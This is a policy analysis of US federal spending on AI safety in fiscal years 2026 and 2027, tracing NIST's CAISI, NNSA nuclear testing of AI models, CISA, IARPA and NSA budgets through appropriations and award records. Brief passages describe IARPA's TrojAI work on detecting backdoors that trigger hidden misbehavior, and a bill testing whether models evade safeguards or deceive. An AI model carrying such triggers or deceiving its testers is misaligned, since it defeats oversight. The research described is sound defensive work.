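Such a list could explain why the FY2018 amount for DARPA's main AI project fell by $12.9 million after the request. If the FY2018 statement includes a cut of about that size, Congress reduced the request. If it lists no cut, DARPA or the department probably moved the money afterward. The total available for the research is the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone attributing a decline in AI research to Congress.

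### FY2027 so far

The House Appropriations Committee's FY2027 bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), follows the pattern of the FY2026 act. The committee reported it on 15 May 2026 with $1 billion for STRS and no amount specified for AI. The bill reserves $274.6 million of the account for selected projects, leaving $725.4 million for the laboratories, 14 percent less than in FY2026.

The accompanying document, House Report 119-652, provides up to $15 million of that smaller total for CAISI, 50 percent more than the FY2026 maximum. The administration wants $27 million, which is $16 million above NIST's base of $11 million. The committee would allow about a quarter of that increase.

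The committee directs NIST to use part of the $15 million for grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify their location. Location checks could help the government enforce export controls, and some people regard control over advanced chips as a way to reduce the risks of advanced AI. But the grants would not test any model for dangerous behavior, and the committee does not justify them as a way to prevent serious harm. An estimate should leave them out of the narrow count, though it could not subtract them precisely because the report gives no amount for them.

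The committee gives NIST further AI assignments without separate funding. Within 180 days of enactment, NIST would have to publish a voluntary framework for managing the security of AI systems throughout their use, as well as guidance on the risks of open-source models. The guidance, headed "Open Source AI Safety", fits the broad definition, though it mostly concerns security risks such as malicious changes to a model and data leaks.

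The report also provides up to $6 million for standards on screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which could make it harder to obtain the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. In FY2026, the Senate committee linked similar work to the misuse of AI. The House committee does not make that link, so its $6 million is better classified as biosecurity spending, even though the screening might stop an attacker who used AI to plan an attack.

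The House committee's report also differs from FY2026 in setting no minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole, a change that has attracted less attention than the higher maximum for CAISI. In the same section, the committee sets a minimum for quantum science at its FY2026 level, so it could have done the same for AI. If the final statement followed the House report, NIST could give CAISI $15 million, a 50 percent increase, and still reduce its total AI spending by cutting the other $45 million in the AI line.

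None of these amounts is law. Under the continuing resolution that runs to 11 December 2026, CAISI can generally keep spending at about its FY2026 rate, but the chip security grants would normally have to wait. If Congress extends the resolution for the whole year, it may again issue no new statement dividing NIST's money, and researchers would have to rely on the FY2026 instructions and whatever spending plan NIST provides.

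### Bills that would authorize CAISI

Congress is also considering bills about CAISI's future that would provide no money. The Commerce Department created and later renamed the institute without a dedicated law, so a future secretary could change its mission or close it more easily than if Congress had established it.

Several lawmakers want to give CAISI a legal foundation. A bill text dated 21 April 2026 from the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) opens with a title on AI standards, testing and evaluation, the first part of which covers CAISI. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, opens its proposals for governing frontier AI with a section on the center.

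H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year but would not supply any money. The House committee's $15 million, if it became part of a final agreement, would guide how NIST divides an actual appropriation. The difference between the two figures therefore does not mean that one part of Congress is offering CAISI more than another.

Even if appropriators used the authorized amount as guidance, it would not necessarily raise CAISI's funding. The $20 million is twice the FY2026 maximum but $7 million less than the administration's FY2027 request, so opponents of the full request could cite it as the proper limit.

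House and Senate rules against appropriating more than an authorized amount would probably not settle that argument, because they apply to the text of an appropriations bill, where CAISI has no amount of its own. If appropriators continue to fund the center through a lump sum for NIST's laboratories and name its share only in a report, the committees could recommend $27 million for a center authorized at $20 million without putting either figure in the act.

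## Agencies whose documents give no separate figure

CAISI has no row in NIST's tables, but NIST and Congress both publish an amount for it. Several other agencies do similar work but publish no separate amount for it. The Energy Department combines the work with other activities in a larger budget line, the Department of Homeland Security pays for it from general staff budgets, and the intelligence agencies keep the amount secret.

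### Nuclear tests of AI models

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, tests whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment, presumably because only people with secret knowledge can judge whether an answer would help a bomb-maker. Anthropic reports that after a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave it a set of warning signs for telling dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. Anthropic and NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

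This work clearly meets the narrow definition of AI safety. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) places it under Nuclear Threat Science, a subprogram that leads NNSA's work on how AI, and large language models in particular, changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. NNSA also wants to develop and keep experts who can evaluate the nuclear and radiological knowledge in frontier models.

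The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* adds the enacted amounts for FY2026. In millions of dollars, the path from the appropriation to the AI work looks like this:

| Level | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation appropriation | 2,396.0 | 2,284.6 | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 |
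| Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response | 530.9 | 630.0 | 531.5 | 685.6 |
| Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation | 507.1 | 596.9 | 498.3 | 650.6 |
| Nuclear Threat Science | 148.0 | 190.5 | 148.0 | 200.1 |
| Assessment of AI models | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The smallest published amount that contains the AI work is therefore $148.0 million for FY2026. That amount also funds research on defeating improvised nuclear devices, experiments with explosives and nuclear materials, and exchanges with the United Kingdom and France. The budget justification doesn't indicate what share goes to AI. At 1 percent, NNSA would be spending about $1.5 million on AI assessments, and at 10 percent it would be spending $14.8 million, more than CAISI's entire budget.

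Year-to-year changes in the Nuclear Threat Science budget line do not reveal the cost of NNSA's tests of Claude either. Congress provided $147.660 million in FY2024 and $147.979 million in FY2025, an increase of 0.2 percent, although the tests started in the middle of FY2024 and continued into FY2025. The tests may have cost very little, or NNSA may have paid for them by spending less on something else.

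For FY2026, NNSA requested 29 percent more for the subprogram, but Congress provided the same amount as the year before. The flat funding probably did not stop the AI assessments. NNSA had asked to "maintain" its framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability, which suggests that the existing budget already covered the work.

For FY2027, NNSA wants to "advance" the framework, so some of the requested $52.1 million increase for Nuclear Threat Science is probably for AI. But NNSA explains its increases under broad headings and doesn't give an amount for each. It lists AI under "Nuclear Security Assessments", after faster reviews of new civilian reactors. The money would help NNSA assess, for example, how AI tools combined with openly available computer code could increase an adversary's abilities.

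The Department of Energy also divides the appropriation by site, including the national laboratories, which supply much of the expertise. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia account for $264.5 million of the $498.3 million for Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation in FY2026. The table does not divide each laboratory's amount by activity, so each amount also includes emergency response and nuclear forensics, which traces the origin of nuclear material.

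NNSA divides its budget into lines that Congress uses to control spending, and AI assessment is not one of them. This is enough to explain the missing figure without a secrecy rule. The details of a test may be classified, but NNSA does not say that the test's overall cost is.

### Energy Department figures that measure something else

The Department of Energy publishes amounts for AI that are easy to mistake for safety spending. In the FY2027 budget, the Office of Management and Budget describes a $1.2 billion commitment to AI across the department to improve energy systems, among other aims. The department's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which covers the separate account for nuclear weapons, lists $115 million to "accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI". This money came from a 2025 law outside the annual appropriations process.

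Both amounts are mainly for using AI. Some of the money could pay for checking that the department's own systems work reliably, which might meet the broad definition, but neither description specifies an amount for that. The $115 million has its own row because Congress wrote its purpose and amount into law, which it has not done for NNSA's tests of commercial models.

A smaller award to NNSA is more closely related to AI safety. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old computer systems, has awarded NNSA $28.372 million for three projects. One would automate the mapping of wildfires near nuclear sites, and another would move a tool for assessing radiation emergencies to the cloud. The third would give NNSA the infrastructure to build, deploy and test AI models for nuclear security, according to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial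 Intelligence Security Infrastructure*.

The third project must cost less than the $28.4 million award, which also funds the other two. An equal split would give it $9.5 million, but there is no evidence that the award is split equally. Even the project's actual share would overstate safety spending, because NNSA would use the infrastructure to develop its own AI as well as to test models for threats.

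The investment began in December 2025, so it falls in FY2026, but the award is not an annual amount. NNSA has obligated $7.8 million across the three projects so far. This money is separate from the Nuclear Threat Science line, so it does not narrow the range for that line. Agencies usually have to repay at least part of such awards from their own appropriations, so counting both the award and the repayments would count some money twice.

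### Staff time at Homeland Security

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and local governments protect essential systems. In April 2024 it published a playbook for companies that covered the dangers of AI, according to PYMNTS's *White House Budget Axes Cybersecurity Agency Misinformation Programs*. The playbook called for stronger safeguards as essential industries adopt AI. This work on AI security fits the broad definition.

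The main cost of such a document is paying the people who write and review it. If they are regular employees, their salaries come from CISA's operating budget whether they spend the month on AI or on ransomware. Their timesheets record their hours but may not record what they worked on.

CISA's budget lines are organized by office and type of hazard. AFCEA, an association for defense and communications professionals, lists bombing prevention, chemical security and international affairs among the lines that would receive no funding in FY2027. A guide to using AI safely in chemical plants might need staff from chemical security, cyber defense and the office that works with companies. If one of those lines lost its funding, the budget table would not show whether the AI work had ended or moved to another office.

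Cybersecurity Dive reports that the FY2027 request would cut CISA's funding by $386 million and eliminate 867 positions, or 23 percent of the total, leaving 2,865 employees. The cuts could well reduce the time available for AI security, but not necessarily by the same percentage. Managers might protect AI work because it is new, or drop it because the law does not require it.

Summaries of the department's budget can also pair a large amount with a narrow description. A table in GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* lists $2.5 billion beside an entry about tools for monitoring computer networks. That is roughly CISA's whole budget, so it almost certainly covers far more than the tools. The figure is 227 times CAISI's budget and has no practical use as an upper limit on spending for CISA's AI security work.

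A better approach is to estimate the cost from staff time. If five people spent half their time on a playbook for a year, their time would cost between $360,000 and $423,000 before benefits, at the salaries NIST lists for most of its proposed AI jobs. This staffing is hypothetical, and contractors or a long legal review could double the cost. Still, a single guide probably costs hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than tens of millions, so leaving one out would hardly change a government-wide total.

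Leaving out every small contribution of this kind is riskier. If Homeland Security and the other members of CAISI's AI task force each lend a few experts, the combined cost of their time could equal a noticeable fraction of CAISI's budget, even though none of the agencies would consider it an AI safety program.

The department's Science and Technology Directorate may be different, because a research office normally plans its work in projects with their own budgets. If the directorate tests AI systems, a manager there probably knows what the tests cost. But GovCIO's table lists $754 million for the directorate, and as at NNSA, the published line is too large to show that cost.

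### Public research with a secret budget

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the military. Its TrojAI program looked for ways to detect hidden behavior deliberately planted in an AI model. Such a model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when it encounters a trigger, such as a particular sticker. The buyer of a finished model needs a way to find this behavior without knowing what the trigger looks like.

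Very little about the research was secret. IARPA described the program's aims, researchers published their methods, and NIST ran tests that let teams compare their detectors. The program belongs in the broad count because, like DARPA's GARD, it dealt with attempts to deceive machine-learning systems. Unlike DARPA, however, IARPA does not publish yearly amounts for its unclassified programs.

The difference comes from which budget funds each agency. IARPA's money is part of the National Intelligence Program, which combines the intelligence activities of many agencies. The government publishes the total requested for that program and, after the fiscal year ends, the total appropriated. A 2007 law requires it to publish the appropriated total unless the President decides that doing so would harm national security. The amounts for individual agencies and programs generally remain classified.

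Congress follows the same practice. It passed the FY2026 intelligence authorization as part of the annual defense authorization. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* has the same formal standing as the statements that accompany appropriations acts, but the intelligence committees put their detailed amounts in a classified annex. Even that annex would not show how much TrojAI received, because its amounts are authorizations, and the appropriations are mostly in the defense appropriations act, inside larger accounts.

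The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect AI systems from foreign attackers and thieves. Apollo Research (2025), an organization that tests AI models for deception, points to two sections of the FY2026 law that also require the NSA's director to identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI systems. The center is the obvious place for this work, but the public provisions do not specify funding for it.

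It is unclear which published total includes the center, because the NSA receives money through both the National Intelligence Program and the Military Intelligence Program. For the military program, too, the Defense Department publishes only a total. Both totals are in the tens of billions of dollars, too large to be a useful upper limit on the center's budget.

Officials keep the parts secret for two main reasons. An adversary could use a series of yearly amounts to see where intelligence priorities are changing, and each published part would make the rest easier to work out. These reasons are fairly convincing for the AI Security Center, whose size might indicate how closely the NSA examines American models for weaknesses. They are much weaker for TrojAI, because anyone could already read what the program did, and its cost would have been too small a fraction of the total to reveal anything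 by subtraction.

DARPA's ANSR, which peaked at $19 million a year, gives a rough idea of what IARPA's TrojAI may have cost, although a program that mostly analyzes existing models could be cheaper. Public contract and grant records may show part of what individual teams received. TrojAI's FY2026 spending could be zero, because the program began in 2019 and IARPA's programs usually last about five years.

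### What disclosure could and could not reveal

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for records that it already holds. The agency does not have to calculate a new figure to answer the request, so a request may not produce one if nobody there has worked out the cost. The agency can also withhold properly classified information.

| Work | Closest published amount | Does the agency have its own figure? |
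|---|---|---|
| NNSA's assessments of AI models | $148.0 million for Nuclear Threat Science in FY2026 | Probably, in its instructions to the laboratories |
| NNSA's infrastructure for AI | $28.4 million for three projects | Almost certainly |
| CISA's guidance on AI | About $2.5 billion for the agency | Probably not |
| IARPA's TrojAI | Total for the National Intelligence Program | Yes, but classified |
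| NSA's AI Security Center | Total for either intelligence program | Probably, but classified |

The modernization award is the most promising case for a request, because NNSA almost certainly costed the three projects separately to reach a figure as exact as $28,372,000. NNSA is somewhat less likely to have a separate figure for its AI assessments. Contractors run its laboratories and need funded instructions for their work. An instruction to assess frontier models would normally have a budget, but NNSA might include the work in a wider task on emerging threats.

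NNSA's work for other agencies should leave a clearer record. Section 3117 of the FY2026 defense authorization limits NNSA's AI research to nuclear security missions. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in a database of AI laws, NNSA may still support national security AI research outside the Energy Department if it recovers the full cost. If CAISI asked for help under this rule, NNSA would have to calculate a price. The payment would be in CAISI's budget, so including it under NNSA as well would count it twice.

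If nobody tracked the time spent on CISA's playbook, a records request can't produce a figure for it. Congress could direct CISA to estimate the cost, or OMB could order a crosscut on AI safety. Either would produce new estimates that depend on how managers remembered and divided their employees' time, so they would be less reliable than figures from a contract or a project budget.

Congress can also make future spending easier to track by putting the work in a named program. In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced H.R. 9965, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program at the Energy Department. The national laboratories would test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around safeguards or behave deceptively,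 according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government already evaluate such risks, and the bill would bring the work into a formal team. The bill would not fund the program, but NNSA could list it under its own heading in its budget justification, and appropriators could name it in their reports. Even then, the first published amount might be for existing work that NNSA had moved under the new heading.

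## Spending plans, obligations and award records

In FY2025 NIST assigned $51.0 million in appropriations to its AI line but obligated $38.2 million. For FY2026 it assigned $56.0 million and expected to obligate $70.0 million. Both pairs of figures come from the technology program table in NIST's FY2027 submission, and the mismatches are not errors.

NIST's research money does not expire, so whatever NIST has not committed by 30 September carries over to the next fiscal year. On the AI line, NIST obligated $12.8 million less than the appropriation in FY2025 and planned to obligate $14.0 million more than the appropriation in FY2026. Most of that $14.0 million is therefore probably money carried over from FY2025. The other $1.2 million may come from older balances or from commitments that NIST canceled.

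| Line, in millions of dollars | FY2025 appropriated | FY2025 obligated | Obligated share | FY2026 appropriated | FY2026 expected obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 51.0 | 38.2 | 75% | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 60.2 | 97% | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 40.2 | 98% | 57.4 | 59.6 |

AI was the exception in its program, and NIST does not explain why. Staff losses are one possible reason. NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, according to an earlier presentation in the Gates and Szakal series. The submission lists 67 full-time equivalents for the AI line's 81 positions, or 83 percent. But the quantum and biotechnology lines have the same percentage, so NIST probably applied a formula. The figures cannot show whether AI had more vacancies than other subjects.

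Timing may be a better explanation. The same presentation, dated 11 June 2025, includes a plan to invest $10.0 million of the account's existing funding in AI that year. If this money was redirected from other laboratory work, NIST had less than four months to commit it before the year ended. The redirection would also explain up to $10 million of the gap between the $35.0 million AI base in the FY2025 submission and the $51.0 million that NIST now reports for that year. But timing can't explain everything, because NIST planned to invest another $8.0 million in quantum science and obligated nearly all of the quantum line.

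### Why the $70 million is only a forecast

Only the appropriation in the FY2026 "Enacted" column was enacted. The obligations are NIST's estimate from partway through the year, and there are good reasons to think that estimate was too high.

NIST assumed it would end FY2026 with nothing left in the account, although it had $51.2 million left at the end of FY2024 and $81.0 million at the end of FY2025. The breakdown by type of cost also looks provisional. For the whole technology program, the entry for miscellaneous services from outside government rises from $8.6 million in FY2025 to $62.7 million in FY2026, then falls to $10.9 million in the FY2027 base. NIST seems to have put money there that it had not yet decided how to spend.

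If NIST again obligated about three quarters of what the AI line had available, the FY2026 figure would be about $52 million. The actual amount should appear in the FY2028 submission. Until then, a chart of obligations would show NIST's AI spending rising by 83 percent in one year, although the appropriation grew by 10 percent. Much of the apparent increase is work that NIST had planned to pay for a year earlier.

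NIST assigned $56.0 million to AI, which meets the $55 million minimum in the FY2026 explanatory statement. If it obligated only $45 million of that by September, it could carry over the rest and spend it on AI later. Low obligations would therefore show delay, but not necessarily a departure from what Congress wanted.

None of these amounts is specific to CAISI, and NIST does not report how much of the line's unspent money belonged to the center. CAISI's FY2026 funding could therefore have ranged from $11 million, its base from appropriations, to $25 million if all of the extra $14.0 million belonged to it. The higher figure is unlikely because CAISI accounts for only a fifth of the line, but nothing in the submission rules it out.

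### Are NIST's spending plans public?

The spending plan that Congress requires is the document most likely to settle the question. According to NIST's June 2025 presentation, NIST usually drafts the plan, the Commerce Department and OMB review it, and Congress approves it before the money reaches NIST.

NIST does not appear to have published its spending plan for FY2025 or FY2026. Gates and Szakal's slides from March 2026 and June 2026 both include a box for executive branch review of the FY2026 plan. The box is one step on a calendar of the whole budget cycle, which includes both past and future events, so it does not prove that the review was still under way in either month.

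The best public substitute for a spending plan is the "enacted" column in the next budget submission. The $56.0 million for AI at NIST is presumably the amount in NIST's plan, or close to it. The column is published several months after the plan, without the breakdown of that figure that would identify CAISI.

OMB's public apportionments show when the account received its money. OMB (2026) released 15 more days of funding on 21 February, one day before the 30-day deadline that followed the act. It released another 15 days on 6 March, and a third letter on 20 March covered the period to 10 April. OMB approved a full-year apportionment on 10 April. NIST worked without its full-year amount for 11 weeks after the President signed the act, and then had less than six months to commit the rest. This is another reason to doubt that it spent everything.

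The apportionment contains no line for AI or CAISI. OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, from a website that republishes OMB's data in readable form, shows that OMB divided $907.8 million of the account by quarter and set other amounts apart for semiconductor programs, disaster relief and projects selected by members of Congress. Most of CAISI's money must be in the quarterly amounts. The only separate line that can be connected to CAISI is $5.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which did not come from NIST's appropriation.

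OMB can also make a spending plan a condition of releasing money. In an FY2026 apportionment for the National Science Foundation's main research account, reproduced on OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, OMB allowed NSF to pay only salaries and legally required costs until the agency provided a detailed plan. A later apportionment on OpenOMB gave NSF 15 days to provide one. The plan had to include a breakdown of funding, milestones and expected contracts. The published apportionments include this requirement but not the plan itself, so outsiders cannot read the breakdown.

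Even these records are not always available. OpenOMB once posted a notice that OMB's site was offline and that OpenOMB could not post new apportionments until the site returned.

### The $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund

In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund awarded the AI Safety Institute $10 million, the same amount that Congress reportedly allowed the institute for that year. The General Services Administration, which houses the fund, announced the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The money was for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, writing guidance and doing technical research. The announcement's headline total of $13.8 million also includes $3.8 million for a data system used in nuclear emergencies.

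NIST's submission lists a $4.3 million transfer from GSA in FY2025 for "IT modernization". This was the second installment of the same award. OpenOMB's record for that year shows the fund's line in the account rising from $5.7 million to $10.0 million when the $4.3 million was added. The award's $10 million total therefore already includes this transfer, which makes up less than half of it.

By comparing the apportionments with NIST's balances, we can follow the award through three fiscal years:

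| Date or period | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Fund announces the award | $10.0 million |
| 1 October 2024 | First installment still uncommitted at NIST | $5.7 million |
| FY2025 | Second installment arrives | $4.3 million |
| FY2025 | NIST's obligations, by subtraction | $4.8 million |
| 1 October 2025 | Still uncommitted | $5.2 million |
| By the end of April 2026 | Total obligated since the start | $6.2 million |

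The final figure comes from the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. It implies that NIST obligated about $1.4 million of the award in the first seven months of FY2026 and had $3.8 million left. These amounts, which come from subtraction, would differ slightly if NIST cancelled and reused any of the commitments.

It is unclear whether this spending is part of the AI line. Its subject suggests that it is, but the amounts are hard to reconcile with that. If the $38.2 million obligated in FY2025 included $4.8 million from the fund, NIST used only $33.4 million of the line's appropriation. It would then have carried over $22.8 million, made up of $17.6 million of appropriated money and $5.2 million from the fund. But NIST added only $14.0 million to the line's expected obligations for FY2026. It may have recorded the fund's money under another heading,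 or it could have shifted some of the unspent appropriation to other laboratory work.

In an estimate of FY2026 spending on CAISI, the award could add at most $5.2 million to what NIST spent from its appropriation. NIST must repay some of the award. It has made 20 percent of the expected repayment, but the fund's page doesn't give the expected total, so the dollar amount repaid can't be calculated from that page.

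The figure of $10 million is easy to misattribute because it is the size of this award, the reported maximum for the institute in FY2024, the amount NIST planned to invest in AI in 2025, and the maximum for CAISI in FY2026. A news article that mentions "$10 million for the institute" could mean any of these except perhaps the 2025 amount, which was for AI at NIST generally.

### Work that other agencies pay for

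NIST also does work for other federal agencies, which paid it $113.0 million in FY2025. It expected $110.3 million from them in FY2026. The Defense Department was the largest customer, at $39.5 million for FY2026, and Homeland Security accounted for $15.7 million. NIST sorts these payments by customer in one table and by its own budget lines in another, so neither table shows what a particular agency bought.

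The second table lists zero for AI in every year. The simplest explanation is that no agency pays CAISI for tests, but an AI project could also be recorded under fundamental and applied metrology (the science of measurement), a broad heading that covers 84 percent of NIST's FY2025 reimbursable work. The zero is therefore fairly good evidence that the AI line has no large outside customer, but weaker evidence that nobody pays NIST to evaluate AI.

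Payments from CAISI to other agencies are just as hard to trace. The technology program obligated $9.4 million in FY2025 for goods and services from other federal agencies. That total would probably include any payment CAISI made to a national laboratory for help with a test, along with purchases for quantum and biotechnology research.

One agency may lend staff to another without charging for them. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the six organizations that started CAISI's national security task force. By May 2026, the task force had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. In a hypothetical case where 20 experts each gave half their time, the salaries for that time would total between $1.4 million and $1.7 million a year at the rates NIST lists for most of its proposed AI jobs. That would be more than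 a tenth of CAISI's base, and none of it would appear in NIST's budget.

NIST explains in a note to its staffing table that most of its scientists divide their time among projects with different funding sources, so it estimates positions statistically. The 93 positions in the AI line may therefore not correspond to 93 identifiable people.

### Following an NSF grant to its account

Award records instead start with a named recipient and a signed commitment, which the reader tries to trace back to a budget account. The two main databases are USAspending.gov and NSF Award Search, which covers only NSF's awards but includes a summary of each project.

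NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program funded a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois on AI systems that generate sequences. The easiest way to find it is to search for the program's name or its abbreviation, SLES, which many of the award titles include. When several universities work together, NSF often makes a separate award to each one under a shared title, so a reader who stops at the first result may count only one university's share.

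The NSF record gives the award number, dates, amount, responsible division and source of funds. Private donors contributed to this program, and NSF keeps donations apart from its appropriations, so the record should show whether an award used public money, private money or both. Checking every award would show how much of the announced $10.9 million came from private donors, a figure that is currently assumed.

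The USAspending entry for the same award number lists the Treasury account that funded the project, which for publicly funded awards of this type is Research and Related Activities. NSF's budget has no row for the safety program, so the award can be traced to that account but not to an amount that Congress or NSF intended to spend on AI safety that year.

### Following a DARPA contract

SRI's contract under DARPA's AIQ program, awarded on 15 May 2025, is easier to find than most defense contracts because the government published a notice that names the program. Readers can use the contract number in such a notice to find the USAspending record, which lists the amounts committed so far and any changes to the contract.

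The record should link the contract to the Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-Wide account. It may also identify the type of research, such as basic or applied. It has no field for the program element, so the reader has to look up AIQ in DARPA's budget book, where it probably falls under 0602025E. But DARPA signed the contract in FY2025, before it moved its programs to new elements, so the first payment probably came from an older element.

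Other military offices sign some contracts on DARPA's behalf, using money from DARPA's budget. A search limited to DARPA as the awarding agency misses these contracts. Searching by funding agency as well finds more of them. The Defense Department delays its contract data by 90 days, so contracts signed in the last weeks of FY2026 do not appear until December.

### Where award searches go wrong

Searching for "AI safety" misses relevant work because award titles tend to follow the priorities of the office that wrote them. For example, GSA described the institute's $10 million award as support for the AI Safety Institute. The fund's page describes it as an improvement in AI evaluations and names neither AISI nor CAISI, while NIST's budget calls the second installment IT modernization. A search for the institute by name would find only the first description.

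A wider search brings in unrelated work. NIST is giving the nonprofit MITRE Corporation $20 million for two AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for critical infrastructure. "AI" and "critical infrastructure" are both sensible search terms for safety spending, but much of this work supplies AI tools to industry. The $6 million that NIST awarded to Carnegie Mellon University is a better candidate for the broad count, since it pays for research on testing and evaluating modern AI. Classifying either award requires reading the description of the work.

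The totals also do not show when agencies obligate the money. MITRE's $20 million would equal 36 percent of the AI line's FY2026 appropriation if NIST had obligated all of it that year from that line, but the announcement alone does not establish the timing or the budget line. NSF obligates a standard grant in full at the start, while the Defense Department often obligates a research contract in stages. A four-year, $1.2 million award might therefore have first-year obligations of $1.2 million if it were a standard NSF grant and $300,000 if it were a DARPA contract. USAspending also lists a contract's potential value, which includes options that the government may never use.

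The Technology Modernization Fund's page *Our investments* defines similar stages for its awards. The fund has transferred 37 percent, or about $10.5 million, of its $28.4 million award to the National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency has obligated $7.8 million, and only that figure measures spending to date. The fund also has $52.1 million in classified investments, which it does not itemize.

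When an agency cancels part of an award, it records a reduction, often in a later fiscal year than the original commitment, so a figure copied before the cancellation can become outdated. NIST's research account recovered $10.2 million in FY2025 from earlier commitments. NIST could then commit that money again, so adding up new obligations over several years without subtracting the reductions could count some of it twice.

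Award records are also unreliable for subawards. A company that wins a DARPA contract may pass part of it to a university, and the company is responsible for reporting the transfer. If it doesn't, the records won't show the university's safety research. If it does, a careless researcher can count the university's share twice, once in the main contract and again as a subaward. Payments further down the chain usually go unreported.

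Some award records reveal almost nothing about AI safety spending. The companies that run the nuclear weapons laboratories work under very large management contracts, and a test of a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear weapons would be one task among thousands. The contract's public description covers running the laboratory, so a researcher could not learn from it that the test took place.

The largest NIST expense missing from award records is staff pay and benefits, which made up $75.8 million, or 55 percent, of the $138.6 million that the technology program obligated in FY2025. Government salaries are not awards, so even a perfect search of USAspending awards would miss more than half of the program's obligations. Award records are much more complete for NSF, which spends most of its money on grants. Comparing the two agencies by awards alone would therefore make NSF look more important to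 AI safety than it is.

### Measuring the errors

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often searches for AI safety spending misclassify federal awards. A researcher can estimate the share of false matches in a particular search by reading a random sample of the results. If a search returns 200 awards and only 80 are about AI safety, an unchecked count would wrongly include the other 120, or 60 percent of the total.

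Missed awards are harder to measure because they are scattered among the 9,800 that the search didn't return. If the researcher reads 100 of those at random and finds no safety project, up to about 3 percent of the 9,800 could still be safety awards. This limit comes from a standard statistical rule, which divides three by the sample size to get an approximate upper limit with 95 percent confidence. Three percent would be 294 awards, more than three times the number the search found. Reading 1,000 without finding any would lower the limit to about 29 awards.

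Missing one $10 million contract distorts a spending total more than missing 20 grants of $100,000 each, so it is better to read every large award in the relevant offices and sample only the small ones. If an agency has its own list of awards under a named program, that list is better still.

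## An estimate for fiscal year 2026, worked step by step

The published amounts for federal spending on AI safety in FY2026 add up to about $11 million under the narrow definition and about $60 million under the broad one. Neither total includes work whose cost no agency has published, and under the broad definition that work may well cost more than the work that is counted.

### The counting rules

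The estimate follows five rules:

1. Count one fiscal year. Money belongs to FY2026 only if Congress provided it for that year. This excludes the $27 million requested for CAISI in FY2027 and the institute's $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which dates from 2024, although NIST had not yet committed $5.2 million of it when FY2026 began.
2. Use one measure, the enacted amount. DARPA's programs have no enacted amounts of their own, so the request stands in for them, with a label.
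3. Count only public money. Grants from foundations and free access to companies' models stay out.
4. Count each dollar once, even if several agencies report it.
5. Give a source for every entry, so that a reader can check it or remove it.

For NIST, the estimate uses the agency's reported figures of $56.0 million for AI and $11 million for CAISI because they are specific amounts. The explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives $55 million and $10 million, but Congress set these only as a minimum and a maximum.

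Both figures should also come from the same document. Congress's pair and NIST's pair each leave $45 million for NIST's other AI work. Subtracting Congress's $10 million from NIST's $56.0 million instead leaves $46 million, which includes $1 million that doesn't correspond to any real work.

Spending on DARPA's AI Forge program could be counted several times, because DARPA (2026) describes the program as a joint effort with NSF and CAISI. A $3 million university project could appear in DARPA's budget book, NSF's award database and a CAISI announcement, and counting all three entries would add $9 million to the total instead of $3 million. If CAISI contributes staff time, its $11 million already covers that cost.

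### The totals

The $11 million for CAISI is the only amount for a named body that tests AI for dangerous abilities. For the other entries, we have to judge from a description of the work whether it counts as AI safety.

NIST says its AI work brings consistency to the measurement of AI systems' "performance, reliability, and security". Reliability and security meet the broad definition, but measuring performance may have nothing to do with safety. NIST does not publish how it divides its spending among the three, so the broad total includes all of the remaining $45 million, which probably overstates NIST's contribution. DARPA's ANSR program, which aims to make AI systems robust and assured, adds $4 million, which Forecast International reports as the FY2026 request.

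| Entry | How it enters the count | Source | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Amount named in a document | NIST | $11.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Rest of NIST's AI line | Assigned from its description | NIST, by subtraction | Not counted | $45.0 million |
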